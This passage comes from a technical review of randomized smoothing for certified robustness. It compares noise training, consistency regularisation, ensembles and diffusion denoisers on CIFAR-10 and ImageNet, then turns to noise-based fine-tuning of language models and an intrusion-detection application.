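The comparison slightly favours the newer method because, on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues chose the best model for each radius from several hundred settings, while Cohen and colleagues had four noise levels. With 10,000 test images, this selection could plausibly add a point or two, far less than the gains in the table. The seven-point gain on ImageNet is less certain on its own, but the improvement appears at every radius.

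Tighter certificates cannot explain the improvement, because both papers used the same certificate. More directly, the new classifiers' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the new classifiers are in fact more robust.

This result also helps show where plain noise training is weak. The new method's weight updates still minimise the noisy loss, including the Jensen gap, but the method evaluates that loss at the worst nearby input it can find instead of at the training image. The noisy loss at clean training images is therefore a valid surrogate for the smoothed network's loss, but a network trained on it alone falls well short of the certified accuracy the same architecture can reach.

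### The base network on its own

All of these figures describe the vote. There is less evidence about a single run of a noise-trained network, and it comes from attacks. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moved the nearest errors further from typical images, and that adversarial training moved them even further.

A base network can be robust without its average over noisy inputs being equally robust. Salman and colleagues took base networks trained by ordinary adversarial training, which makes a single run hard to fool, and certified their votes under noise. Certified accuracy was noticeably lower than when the training attacks targeted the average. A second version that added Gaussian noise to the adversarial examples also did worse overall, so the absence of noise in training does not fully explain the gap.

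Noise training also changes which features of an image a base network responds to. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) split the gradient of the loss with respect to the input into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry overall shape and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. They compared standard, noise-trained (σ = 0.1) and adversarially trained networks, and found that how the gradient was distributed across frequencies depended strongly on the training method, the architecture and the data set. They also cite 2019 experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which both noise training and adversarial training could shift sensitivity towards low frequencies on some data sets.

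A linear model suggests why. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, but natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones. If one frequency component has standard deviation s across the images, noise training multiplies its ideal weight by

s²/(s² + σ²).

At σ = 0.1, a component with s = 1 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with s = 0.05 keeps 20%. The network relies much less on fine detail because the noise there is larger than the signal.

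The shift makes networks worse at handling some other kinds of corruption. According to Krishnamachari and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found that networks biased towards low frequencies did better under high-frequency noise and worse under low-frequency noise. Noise training therefore helps most against corruptions that resemble the training noise and is not a general defence against image corruptions.

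Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the sensitivity in each frequency band by the total, so their Fourier curves show how a network's sensitivity is distributed across frequencies but not how large it is overall. If the gradient shrank by the same factor at every frequency, the curve would not change.

### Making predictions steadier under noise

A certificate requires near-unanimous votes, so several methods try to reduce how much the base network's predictions vary from one noisy copy to the next. Consistency regularisation, which Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020, adds a penalty for disagreement between noisy copies. Write p̄ for the vector of class probabilities averaged over noise. A natural measure of disagreement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between probability distributions:

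E KL(p̄ ‖ p(x+ε)) = Σ_c p̄_c (E[−log p_c(x+ε)] + log p̄_c).

The bracket equals the Jensen gap for label c with averaged probabilities. The penalty is therefore this gap averaged over labels drawn from the network's smoothed prediction. Training with the penalty gives the gap more weight than ordinary noise training does.

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) compared this method with others and also built an ensemble by averaging the logits of several networks that differ only in their random seed. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for 110-layer networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. The last column is the average certified radius, where a wrong prediction counts as zero.

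| Training | Networks | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 0.535 |
| Noise only | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 | 0.708 |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 0.756 |
| Noise at adversarial inputs | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 0.707 |
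| Noise at adversarial inputs | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 0.730 |
| MACER | 1 | 62.4 | 48.2 | 33.2 | 19.8 | 0.668 |

MACER trains the network to enlarge the certified radius directly. A single network trained with consistency regularisation has a larger average radius than ten noise-trained networks together, and its accuracy at r = 0 is less than three points below that of a single noise-trained network. Training on adversarial inputs gives about the same average radius but loses much more accuracy. With 500 images, differences of two or three points in a single cell could be due to chance, but the main contrasts are much larger.

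The result suggests that the Jensen gap is a useful penalty when the goal is a certified vote. Removing it would bring the objective closer to the smoothed network's loss, but penalising it more heavily worked better than leaving its weight unchanged. This does not contradict the dropout experiments of Noh and colleagues, who reduced the gap's weight and lowered the test error, because they measured accuracy on clean images, which does not require unanimous predictions under noise.

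Ensembles reduce the variance more directly. Suppose the gap between the correct class's logit and the runner-up's is roughly Gaussian under noise, with mean m and standard deviation s. With two classes, the correct class wins a share Φ(m/s) of the votes, so the radius is σm/s. An ensemble leaves the typical m unchanged and shrinks s. If the fluctuations of any two networks have correlation ζ, averaging k networks multiplies the variance by

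(1 + ζ(k−1))/k.

With ζ = 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55% and enlarge the radius by about a third. The variance cannot fall below ζ times its original value, so the first few networks provide most of the benefit. Horváth and colleagues found that three to five networks achieved most of the improvement. Images with a negative m do not benefit, because lower variance makes the wrong prediction more consistent.

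Horváth and colleagues calculated that, for one example image, using an ensemble of 50 networks instead of one would raise the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network would raise it by only 28%. The ensemble increases the vote share itself, while extra copies only make the estimate of that share more precise.

Two methods offset the extra computation. If the radius of interest is fixed in advance, the procedure can start with 100 copies and use more only when the result is unclear. This needed 55 times fewer copies for a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, but only about six times fewer for a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5. The ensemble can also stop early on a copy if its first five networks agree.

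Another way to reduce variance, used by Delattre and colleagues, is to keep the weights fixed and change how logits are converted into probabilities. Giving all the probability to the top class makes the margin between classes as large as possible, but the output jumps whenever the top class changes. A softer conversion makes the output vary less but shrinks the margin. Choosing a conversion between these extremes improved the certified radius of already trained networks.

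### Denoisers and the results of 2022 to 2026

The largest gains since 2019 came from denoising the image before classifying it. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over f(D(x+ε)), where D is the denoiser. The radius theorem still applies because D and f together form a base classifier. The classifier f no longer needs noise training because D removes the noise.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser, together with a pretrained classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with the 49% and 56% from 2019. Part of the gain comes from scale, because both pretrained models were far larger than the 50-layer network of 2019.

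Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found a remaining weakness. The denoiser estimates the noise as ε̂ and subtracts it, so the classifier receives

x + (ε − ε̂).

For speed, the denoiser runs only once, and any error in its estimate stays in the image. It estimates the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one. At high noise, that average may not look like any real photograph. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the denoised image and the original grew steadily with σ.

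Their remedy resembles the adversarial training of 2019. They search for the noise draw whose denoised image most confuses the classifier, then train the classifier on that image. The method set new records for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST. It also reintroduces a form of noise training, with the denoiser's remaining errors as the noise.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing still certifies only small perturbations and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant, objects to smoothing's sampling because it takes thousands of runs per image and leaves a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which the paper considers too high for security-critical uses.

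The number of runs required is a serious objection, but the failure rate is easy to reduce. When all n noisy copies receive the same vote, the lower bound on the winning share is α^(1/n), where α is the chosen risk of failure. Doubling the number of copies in this case therefore reduces the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the chosen risk.

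*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, without noise training or repeated runs. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the clean image, derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities, and samples from it. Its figures should not be ranked with those of standard smoothing, because its confidence interval covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. The linear approximation also assumes noise vectors that are short, and those used in smoothing are not.

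Direct sampling can test such a certificate. With 100,000 copies, it estimates the true vote share to within about half a percentage point. If the approximation implies a clearly higher share for the same network at the same σ, the approximation is wrong and the extra radius is not guaranteed.

### Noise in language models

Words are discrete, so noise training of language models usually adds noise to the model's internal values instead of to the text. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) presents NoiseFiT, a method that adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states of selected layers during fine-tuning. The loss combines the ordinary cross-entropy on a clean run with two penalties, one for disagreement between clean and noisy runs and one for disagreement between two noisy runs. The second penalty resembles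 consistency regularisation.

Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 832 simple questions and answers, with and without noise. For the largest model, Mistral-7B, 16 of 20 noise settings beat the noise-free version on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but only 3 did on a broad set of exam questions. The best score on the reasoning tasks was 45.84, against 44.34 without noise. Comparing the best of 20 settings with a single baseline overstates the benefit of noise.

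The test for hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, used 208 questions in 17 categories. Another language model graded the answers. Compared with the original model, scores improved in some categories and worsened in others. Each category had about 12 questions, so one answer moves its score by roughly eight points.

These tests measure the model's accuracy on unaltered questions, so they don't show how sensitive its answers are to small changes in a question. The smoothing theorems don't bound this sensitivity either, because *NoiseFiT* runs the model once at test time without averaging, and it scales its noise according to the hidden state, whereas the radius theorem needs a fixed σ. Even a certificate for hidden states would not directly give the number of words an attacker could change without changing the answer.

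Sensitivity is easier to test when the inputs are measurements. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies noise training and voting to a system that flags malicious network traffic, adding noise with σ = 0.25 to the traffic features. In every test, the share of inputs that withstood attack was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. According to the paper, this gap suggests that the certificate, which is based on only 200 noisy copies, is conservative.

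Other explanations are at least as likely. The attacks were designed to fool a different model, a collection of decision trees, and then reused on the smoothed classifier, so they were not tailored to its weaknesses. The two percentages also measure different things, since the robustness figure is a share of the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all inputs. A classifier that is right on 80% of inputs and stays right on all of those under attack scores 100% on the first measure and at most 80% on the second.
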